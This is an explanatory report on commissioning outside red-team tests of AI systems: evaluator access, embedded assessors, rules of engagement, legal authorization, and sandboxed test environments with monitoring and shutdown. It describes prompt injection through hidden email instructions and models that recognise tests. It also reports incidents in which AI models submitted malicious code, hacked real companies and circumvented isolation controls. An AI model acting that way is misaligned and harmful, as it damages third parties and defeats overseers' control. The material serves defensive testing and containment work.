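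Access also creates risks. Evaluators who study a model's safeguards learn how to defeat them, and those who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a report for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Its "Access–Risk Matrix" rates how much each kind of access would contribute to these risks. "High" means the attack or accident would be much harder without that access. The table below gives six of the eight risk categories, and a dash marks a combination the three consider not applicable.

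| Access to | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and responses | medium | – | high | low | medium | medium |
| Model internals, read only | high | – | medium | high | medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | medium | high | high | medium | medium | high |
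| Configuration | – | low | medium | medium | medium | medium |
| Training data | – | medium | low | high | medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | low | medium | high | medium | – |
| Tools and surrounding software | – | – | medium | – | – | high |
| Computing infrastructure | medium | medium | low | medium | high | high |

Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, but every kind of access carries some. Even a tester who can only send requests may find ways around the safeguards, which is often the purpose of the test. The matrix is more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to grant access, because it doesn't estimate how likely a vetted evaluator is to misuse that access.

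Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They drew on 39 experts through three workshops and consultations, and Google supported the project. They covered only closed models and left out government regulators. Some entries are debatable. In the matrix, they mark stolen credentials as not applicable to tools and surrounding software, but elsewhere they list them as a risk of that same access, because it can include log-in tokens. This row matters most for the office assistant, because a contractor testing it will probably never see the model's weights, which belong to the supplier, but may well hold an account that can open mailboxes and send messages.

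Real cases support the concern about credentials and leaks. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of an outside company's chatbot and used them to extract customer data from Salesforce systems. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues recommend precautions including accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, session logs, and a duty to destroy data afterwards. They assign the technical measures to the developer and make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for nearly all the rest. The easiest of these for the company is to set an expiry date on every test account before the contractor arrives.

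### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Testing by a public body can still cause harm. In a July 2026 test by the institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project, as the institute describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test the most advanced models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and developers may decline to take part. Under the order, the government can access a model up to 30 days before its release.

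It is doubtful that the framework is voluntary in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes two government interventions that took place while officials were still drafting it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its most advanced models for nearly three weeks may not feel free to refuse a test.

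As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A company that buys a model should therefore not count government testing as evidence unless it can see the results. Even then, a test of hacking ability would be weak evidence of whether an assistant leaks mail.

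### Assessors inside the developers

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may already do harm while the developer uses it internally. It also argues that such testing is too narrow, because a model may recognise a test and because much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Outsiders cannot check those procedures by sending the model requests. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it was working to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the point about procedures is hard to dispute.

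In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since agreed to rather different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced access for a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, including by holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

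This goes well beyond METR's earlier arrangement with Anthropic. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Such a review can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but the company chooses which documents the reviewers see. A resident team can come across things it did not know to request.

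METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed three weeks later that the right to publish has limits in practice. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. An assessment of safeguards might lose less to redaction, because this one covered how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which involves an unusual number of commercial secrets.

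How far METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the October terms, whose lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. The objection about authority still stands. Anthropic has compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but the law gives those examiners their authority.

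OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and works in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

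Two of the assessors have published details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and assess whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit the grading.

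NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study but agreed that access was much more restrictive than promised. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the one AI companies made in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators.

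A narrow scope exposes fewer secrets and lets readers check whether the assessor answered the question it set out to answer. But the assessor may be unable to pursue a problem just outside that scope, and six weeks leave little time to renegotiate. Using four organisations reduces dependence on any one. METR now works inside two competing developers, which lets it compare them but also creates a risk, described by Charnock and colleagues, that it will carry knowledge from one to the other.

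### When employees talk to the assessors

Embedded assessors learn much of what they know from the host's employees, so both sides need to know what employees may tell assessors. A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when they disagree. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

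The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can be assigned to talk to an evaluator and still disclose something that company policy forbids. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here or whether OpenAI applied its rules unfairly. Either way, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may tell the next assessor less, and the assessor may not notice what is missing. OpenAI's November protocols cover discussions with employees.

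The company with the office assistant can prevent most of this before its contractor arrives. It should list the subjects that staff may discuss freely and those that need approval, and name someone outside the system owner's department who can decide unclear cases the same day. If an employee shares too much in good faith, the company should first correct the rule. The contractor should be free to report that somebody refused to answer a question, even when it cannot publish the question.

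## Authorizing the test and writing its rules

The company has a threat model and people to carry out the test, but it cannot let them begin yet because it can give permission only for what it controls. An attack on the office assistant would pass through a model, machines and services that belong to other firms, and perhaps through the mail of people who don't know about the test.

### Layers of permission

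| Who has a say | What they control | What can happen if nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| The company that owns the assistant | its instructions, permissions and documents | the test is an intrusion |
| The model provider | the model and the customer's account | the provider suspends the account, and the live assistant stops too |
| The cloud host | the machines and network | the host takes the test for a real attack and cuts it off |
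| Connected services, such as a mail provider | their own software and servers | the red team breaks into another firm |
| People whose data may appear | their rights under privacy law | they complain, or a regulator does |

None of them can consent for another. Anthropic, for example, allows outsiders to look for flaws in its systems, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, even those under an Anthropic web address. Permission from the model provider is just as limited. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that more vetted security professionals would get access to models with fewer safeguards. A tester with that access still needs permission from the office assistant's owner before attacking the assistant.

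For the last layer, the company cannot realistically ask everyone who has ever written to its staff for consent. Privacy law may let the company use their mail for security testing without it, but usually on conditions, and the company needs legal advice on what those are. It can avoid most of the problem by testing with invented documents.

### What the law says about permission

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It also lets some victims sue. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw and designed to avoid harm. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

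The policy also fits some AI research poorly. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, says it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, someone who studies whether a chatbot gives false legal advice may not be looking for a security flaw.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorized. This wording seems broad enough to cover a hidden instruction in an email, even though the sender never logs in. Access is authorized only if the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. As passed, the Act has no general defence for good-faith research, so a tester needs consent from someone entitled to give it, preferably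 in writing.

### The older model for written rules

Conventional security testers have long put such consent into rules of engagement. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing, Special Publication 800-115, includes a template for them. According to the AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, the template covers purpose, scope, risks, schedules, access, communications, incidents, data handling, reporting and signatures. Most of this also applies to AI. The Center would add the details that determine how a model behaves, such as its version, connected tools and any memory kept from earlier sessions. It also warns that a security team that writes the rules alone may overlook harms that depend on context, such as discrimination.

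Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the two sides like this:

| The host | The red team |
|---|---|
| sets the scope, goals, threats and priorities, and says which reports or demonstrations it needs | contributes its experience, puts the host's goals first and keeps to the rules and threat models |
| gives reasonable legal protection to testing in good faith | acts in good faith and stays within the bounds |
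| sets a disclosure policy and permits publication after a grace period | reports weaknesses according to that policy |
| settles who handles coordinated disclosure, and keeps the red team informed | handles disclosure if that is its job, and otherwise may ask about progress |

The host's duties matter because the host can reduce the legal risk that red teams face. But the table covers only two parties, and the office assistant involves at least five. A host can promise not to sue, but it cannot promise that its mail provider won't. The company should therefore get the other parties' written consent and attach it to the rules, or list their systems as out of bounds.

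### What each clause prevents

The *purpose* clause names the decision the test will inform and the person who will make that decision. Without this clause, the AI Research Center warns, a test can produce a compelling report that nobody is responsible for acting on. The purpose also determines whether a red team is the right choice. In a NIST pilot, 51 red-teamers tried to make AI applications break their rules, and NIST said this was not meant to imitate real use. A company that wants to know how often honest employees receive a misdirected medical note needs a different kind of study.

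The rules should also identify the *system version*, which includes the model and its instructions, filters, tools and settings. If the provider updates the model during the test and nobody notices, the company may credit its own repair for an improvement caused by the update. If a provider won't disclose a component, the rules should record the omission.

*Scope* should list exact addresses and accounts, because names can mislead. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a model attacked a real business with the same name as a fictional target, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked three companies during security tests*. Anything not on the list should be out of bounds. Testers are most tempted to improvise when they find a promising route through an unlisted system, so the clause should require them to stop, report the route and wait for permission from whoever controls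 that system.

A separate clause lists *permitted and forbidden acts*. Without it, testers have to guess whether they may create accounts, change permissions or send thousands of requests an hour. Some will go further than the host wanted, and others will skip attacks that the host wanted tested. One objection is that detailed rules make a test predictable, and that real attackers obey none of them. The AI Research Center's answer is to fix the target, authority and safety limits but let testers choose how to attack. This leaves room for creativity, but it doesn't make the test realistic, because testers still have limits that real attackers ignore. If the rules forbid deceiving employees, for example, the test can't show whether an attack that relies on deceiving them would work, and the final report should list that attack as untested.

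*Test accounts* let the company tell its red team from a real attacker, who could otherwise pass for a tester during the exercise. Anthropic's bug-bounty rules of May 2026, for example, require researchers to register with a HackerOne address and label their requests with their user name. But in an unannounced exercise, a visible label would reveal the test to the blue team, so only the control group should know which accounts are the red team's.

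The *limits on damage* clause should require the red team to go no further than it needs to prove a weakness. For example, a tester can show that the assistant is able to delete mail without emptying a mailbox. The clause should also name who checks that the technical barriers work. Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left internet access on during tests.

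Even a careful test can expose personal data by accident. Without a rule for this, testers may keep quiet for fear of blame or save the file as proof. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid researchers to keep any data and require them to report accidental access. The ban on keeping data conflicts with the need for evidence, but it is usually enough to note where and when the records were found, their type and how many there were. Prompt reporting also matters legally, because the company may have to decide quickly whether the access counts as a data breach. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* suggests that clear prior authorization may help distinguish such access from a breach under some privacy laws, though it acknowledges that the law is uncertain.

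*Contacts* should include a deputy, phone numbers that are answered at night, and someone at each outside firm. If the assistant starts writing to real customers at two in the morning, the red team needs to reach a person who can switch it off.

The *stop conditions* specify what halts the test and who can restart it. They should also cover severe findings, which the tester may want to explore further while the host wants to preserve the evidence. The AI Research Center observes that without a rule, whoever is running the test at that moment makes this decision.

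A screenshot of one bad answer is weak evidence because it can omit the earlier messages, the settings and any failed attempts. The rules should require a full record of every attempt, including failures, because a success rate cannot be calculated without them. The record should be detailed enough for another expert to reconstruct what happened.

The rules should also cover *tester welfare*, because testers have to read whatever the model writes. The AI Research Center cites an OpenAI paper that recommends informed consent, fair pay and support for outside red-teamers. Without support, testers may leave, or they may quietly avoid the worst material and leave that part of the system untested.

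The *reporting* clause specifies who receives findings, when the red team may publish, and how quickly serious findings must be reported, so that the recipients learn of a dangerous flaw before the final report. The permission also needs an *end date*, on which the test accounts expire too. Without one, a tester who tries another idea a month after the test cannot be sure that it is still legal.

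### Research without a contract

Many people test AI products without an agreement with the company that makes them. They work as ordinary customers, under terms of use that often forbid such testing. The Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers need accounts to study generative AI, and that the company they are studying can restrict those accounts. A provider can therefore end a project without going to court.

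Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues responded to this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) by asking AI developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbour is harder to grant, because a researcher testing safeguards and a criminal evading them may send the same requests. A provider would need a way to tell them apart, such as advance registration, but whoever runs it could turn away critics. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that few companies actively protected such work even then.

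Part of the proposal now exists as a standard text. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which adds to an older one for conventional software. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims. The exemptions come closest to the technical safe harbour, but the company decides much of how far they go. Adoption is voluntary and does not open more systems to testing, and the safe harbor covers only systems that the company owns or controls.

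HackerOne also says that a good safe harbour should apply by default, and that the company should not be able to withdraw it retroactively or decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic's bounty rules do not meet the last condition. They protect a researcher only if, in Anthropic's "sole determination", the researcher made a good-faith effort, so the company that might sue also decides whether the protection applies.

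Bug bounties offer permission and payment, but often for only one kind of flaw. Anthropic's security bounty covers its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks. Those fall under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which people must apply to join and which requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI also commissions work from a network of vetted red-teamers, some of whom take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

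These programmes make it much easier to report a flaw than it was in 2024. They are less helpful to a researcher who wants to publish an unwelcome comparison of several providers, because each programme has its own scope and confidentiality rules. None of them permits an attack on a customer's product, so an outsider who wants to test the office assistant still needs permission from the company that runs it.

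### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a tester followed the rules. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through other suppliers' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and messages about advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

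Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Both timelines could be right if Cathedral counted only the time after it switched to other suppliers' software.

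The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) gives the fullest account of the dispute over the rules in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises The Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems and exaggerating the consequences for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice for security research. It had also told the suppliers about the flaws.

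Whether the business software was in scope depends partly on which rules applied. Chowdhary describes the test as part of a vulnerability disclosure programme, while Ifeng places it under the bug bounty. Under Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy, software run by other suppliers was out of scope. The May 2026 bounty rules do not state this exclusion, and HackerOne's programmes define their scope by the assets they list. Cathedral could argue that Anthropic controlled its own accounts in the software and how it connected them to its systems. Even so, Anthropic could not consent to an attack on a supplier's servers, and telling the supplier afterwards does not replace permission.

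The evidence on data access is also incomplete. The May rules allow a researcher to exploit a flaw only as far as is "minimally required" to prove it. Access to salaries, transcripts and internal messages seems like more than the minimum for one flaw, but Cathedral may have stayed within the limit if each came from a different system and it opened only a record or two in each. The rules also forbid researchers to tell third parties about a flaw without Anthropic's written permission. The Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and a US official said that copies had circulated in the government. Cathedral would have broken this rule if it shared the draft without that permission, but Ifeng's account does not show whether it did.

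The weakness was real either way. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and said that the researchers had found significant problems. He thought managing outside software was hard for every company but that Anthropic could have done better. A tester who breaks the rules can still be right about a flaw, so a host should investigate the tester's conduct and the flaw separately.

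A complete log of the agents' actions, shared with Anthropic, could have settled much of this. Such a log is more necessary when agents do the testing, because they can open many files in 12 hours and their operators may not watch each step. A rule requiring Cathedral to ask before changing targets would have helped even more, since the dispute over scope began when the testing moved from Anthropic's own software to its suppliers' software.

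### Rules for the office assistant

The company can fit its own rules on one page. All the names and details are invented.

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help the manager who accepts the remaining risk decide whether to repair, restrict or keep the assistant as it is. The test asks whether an outsider's mail can make it send out confidential documents. |
| System | A copy of the assistant with the live version's model, instructions, filters and tools. If any of these changes, the test pauses. |
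| Scope | The copy and its log-in page, 20 test mailboxes and the planted documents. Everything else is out of bounds, including the live assistant and all suppliers' systems. |
| Permitted | Sending hidden instructions to the test mailboxes, changing them after each attempt, and attacking the copy's log-in page. |
| Forbidden | Contacting real employees or customers, flooding the system with requests, and following a route into an unlisted system. The red team reports such a route and waits. |
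| Recipients | No real ones. Some of the 20 mailboxes play employees and the others play outsiders. |
| Accounts | The control group issues one to each tester and keeps the list. |
| Damage | The red team takes only planted documents and deletes nothing outside the copy. |
| Real personal data | The tester closes the file, keeps no copy, notes where and when it appeared, and calls Ruth Keller. |
| Contacts | Ruth Keller of the control group, day and night; her deputy, Tom Baird; one person each at the model provider, cloud host and mail provider. |
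| Stopping | Keller can stop the test at any time, and Baird can if she is unreachable. Any tester can pause it. It stops at once if a message leaves the test mailboxes or real data appear. Only Keller can restart it, and she records her reasons. |
| Evidence | A full log of every attempt, successful or not, with the time, the settings and the assistant's actions. |
| Welfare | Testers know in advance what they may have to read, can decline a task without giving a reason, and have access to counselling. |
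| Reporting | Serious findings go to Keller the same day. The full report goes to her, the system owner and the manager who accepts the risk. Nobody publishes without a written agreement on timing. |
| End | The permission and all test accounts expire on the date beside the signatures. |

The manager who accepts the risk and the leader of the red team both sign. The model provider, cloud host and mail provider must also consent, because the copy still uses their services. Their consents go in an annex.

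These rules give up some realism for safety. The twenty new mailboxes lack the old threads, forwarded jokes and half-finished contracts of a real archive, so the assistant may handle hidden instructions differently in them than it would in real mailboxes. The company can reduce the difference by planting a lot of messy, invented mail. Adding real mail would bring back the privacy problem, and the company would need to write new rules first.

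## Building the test environment

Under the company's rules, the test stops if a message leaves the 20 test mailboxes, but written rules cannot block the message. To block it, the company needs a test environment, which is the set of isolated machines, networks, accounts and data where the test is allowed to run.

### Four kinds of environment

The table starts with the safest choice and ends with the most realistic.

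| Environment | Connections | What it can reveal | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copy | none | whether the model obeys a hidden instruction, over many repeats | the machines it runs on, and any real data that somebody copied in |
| Simulated network | invented mail servers, websites and recipients on a closed network | whether an attack works from start to finish, from the incoming mail to the stolen document | whatever lies beyond a connection that the builders forgot |
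| Staging system | a few permitted links to real suppliers | faults in how the model, log-in page and mail service work together | the suppliers' services, and live accounts if the copy shares passwords with them |
| Live production | everything the staff use | whether the blue team notices, and how real permissions and archives affect the attack | real mail, colleagues and customers |

The company can't make a true offline copy, because the supplier runs the model on its own machines and keeps the weights. The company could test its own filters offline by feeding them recorded responses, or run the assistant on a freely downloadable model. Neither would show how often the supplier's model obeys a hidden instruction. Offline copies are more useful to developers, who hold the weights and may want to test a model before they finish its safety training.

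A fully simulated network has the same problem, since it would still need a connection to the model provider. The company's best choice is therefore a staging system with real connections to the model provider, cloud host and mail provider, but with invented people sending and receiving the mail.

Only a test in live production can show whether the blue team would notice an attack during an ordinary working day. The red team can still target planted accounts and documents instead of an employee's real mail. The current rules exclude the live assistant from testing, so the company would have to grant new permission, and it should try the same attack in staging first.

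### Controls that do not depend on the model

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the main current standard, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. It covers tests of AI models and agents for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence, especially when they can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or when the testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover production. For the wider risks of running agents, the agency refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

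The office assistant's test does not measure hacking ability, but most of the advice still applies because the assistant has tools, credentials and a network. The agency's first key action is to work out how an agent could misuse these. The company needs a second threat model for this, because its existing one covers how an outsider could use the assistant to steal documents, not how the assistant could reach anything outside the test. The other key actions are to limit permissions and use credentials that operators can quickly revoke, to test the emergency shutdown, and to fix weaknesses and learn from earlier incidents.

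The Australian Signals Directorate also cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards. A prompt can forbid the model to contact outside systems, but the red team may be trying to make it ignore that kind of instruction. Some tests switch off the built-in safeguards, and others try to defeat them. These safeguards still help, because a model that declines to attack a stranger's server leaves the firewall with less to block, but the firewall has to block the attack if the model doesn't decline.

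### The layers, in order

Agents often write and run their own programs, and a faulty or hostile program can damage the machine it runs on or take control of it. *Isolation of code execution* limits this risk by confining the program to a sandbox, a closed-off space with few permissions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released free tools for this. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the model and Inspect, the software that runs the test, stay outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox.

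The toolkit offers three strengths of sandbox. Docker Compose runs commands in containers, which are quick to set up but share the core of the host machine's operating system. A Kubernetes plugin manages larger groups of containers and can simulate more complex surroundings. For high-risk tests, a Proxmox plugin uses virtual machines, each with its own operating system. AISI also has testers consider separately which tools the model can use, whether it could break out to the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another, since an agent with an open internet connection can reach outside systems without breaking out of its virtual machine.

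When AISI released the toolkit in August 2025, it was mainly worried about accidental damage, though it already ran tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape. In March 2026, it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, the first benchmark to systematically measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A host should look for such results before deciding that a container is enough, but they apply to the models AISI tested, not to their successors.

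The office assistant does not write programs, but the software that opens attachments for it needs similar isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the company's isolation requirements to software that a model's output could compromise.

*Denying outbound connections by default* limits what an agent can reach if it strays or an attacker takes control of it. The firewall blocks every address except those on a short list. For the office assistant, the list would contain the three suppliers' services, and the mail server would refuse any recipient outside the 20 test mailboxes. Indirect routes are harder to close because the services that fetch software packages or look up internet addresses may have their own connections to the outside. OpenAI says it designed its controls so that an attacker or agent that compromises a single service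 cannot reach the internet through that service alone. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want models capable of hacking cut off from the internet by default.

An agent that finds a password can use it wherever it works. *Short-lived credentials with few rights* limit what the agent can reach and for how long. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added recommendations to its security manual that software should preferably use credentials that are issued on demand and soon expire, and should not share credentials between development, testing, staging and production. Keeping credentials separate matters most to the company, because if the copy of the assistant used the live version's credentials, the test could open all 2,000 employees' mail, not just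 the 20 mailboxes prepared for it.

*Planted data* limit the harm when the other barriers fail, because the agent leaks an invented sales forecast instead of a real one. Each planted document should contain a unique phrase. If the phrase turns up outside the test mailboxes, the company knows its containment has failed and which document escaped. Invented organisations should use internet addresses reserved for testing, which nobody can register, so that an agent attacking one does not reach a real business with a similar name.

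*Spending and time limits* stop a test that keeps running unattended, such as two assistants that answer each other all night. The limits should be enforced outside the agent, which might miscount or ignore them. The Engineering Playbook describes the five layers in which AISI builds its own evaluations. One of them, "Connect", sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control their cost. Limits can also hide problems. If the harness ends every session after a few minutes, the company will never see a failure that takes an hour to develop.

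*Logs that the tested model cannot alter* protect evidence from loss or falsification. The harness should write them to a machine on which the agent has no permissions, and should record what the agent did rather than what it reported doing. NIST, NSA and CISA treat protecting monitors as a separate practice, which makes sense because an agent that can disable its monitor can hide everything it does afterwards.

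The layers described so far can all fail unnoticed, and *live monitoring* limits how long a failure stays that way. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that containment is impossible without detection. In a system OpenAI described in August, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. The most serious alerts page three teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

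The company cannot inspect its supplier's model in this way, but it can watch each tool call, which matters more for a mail assistant. The company should occasionally trigger a harmless violation to check that the alarm works.

A *rehearsed shutdown* limits the damage a model can do between the decision to stop it and the moment it stops. Operators should be able to block the model's responses, revoke its credentials and close its connections without its cooperation. During a rehearsal, they might discover that Ruth Keller's deputy lacks the right password, or that messages already waiting in the mail server still go out after the assistant has stopped.

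### How OpenAI contains and stops its models

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it combines these layers. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, in an internal test, OpenAI's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI then tightened the layers and described the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026.

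*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, because it thinks it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. This is a better test than a single inspection before launch because engineers change the systems all the time. But if the models find no way out, that is evidence only about those models and the attacks they tried.

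OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system, which connects all the company's research work that runs models and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to permission checks whose results the system briefly stores, and reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. If Control Room itself fails, output from the most advanced models stops too. A technical fault can therefore interrupt research, but otherwise models would keep running when nobody could halt them.

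The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, which can itself take much longer. In September, an agent in training found a narrow route to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for two and a half hours. If OpenAI's monitors gave this alert the highest severity rating, the pause came well after the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had described in August.

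The difference would matter for the office assistant too. If employees spread their 50,000 daily sessions evenly over eight hours, the live assistant would handle about 60 sessions in 35 seconds and more than 15,000 in two and a half hours. A company that wants a faster stop should therefore decide who may order one alone before it pays for faster machinery. It can copy the main idea cheaply by sending all the assistant's requests to the model through one gateway that can forward them only while it has a current permission.

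### Realism against containment

Every barrier removes something the assistant would meet in real use. A model that usually searches the web may give up early when it has no connection, and the testers may mistake this for good behaviour. A model may also recognise the test because everyone it corresponds with is invented, in which case a clean result is weak evidence of how the live system would behave.

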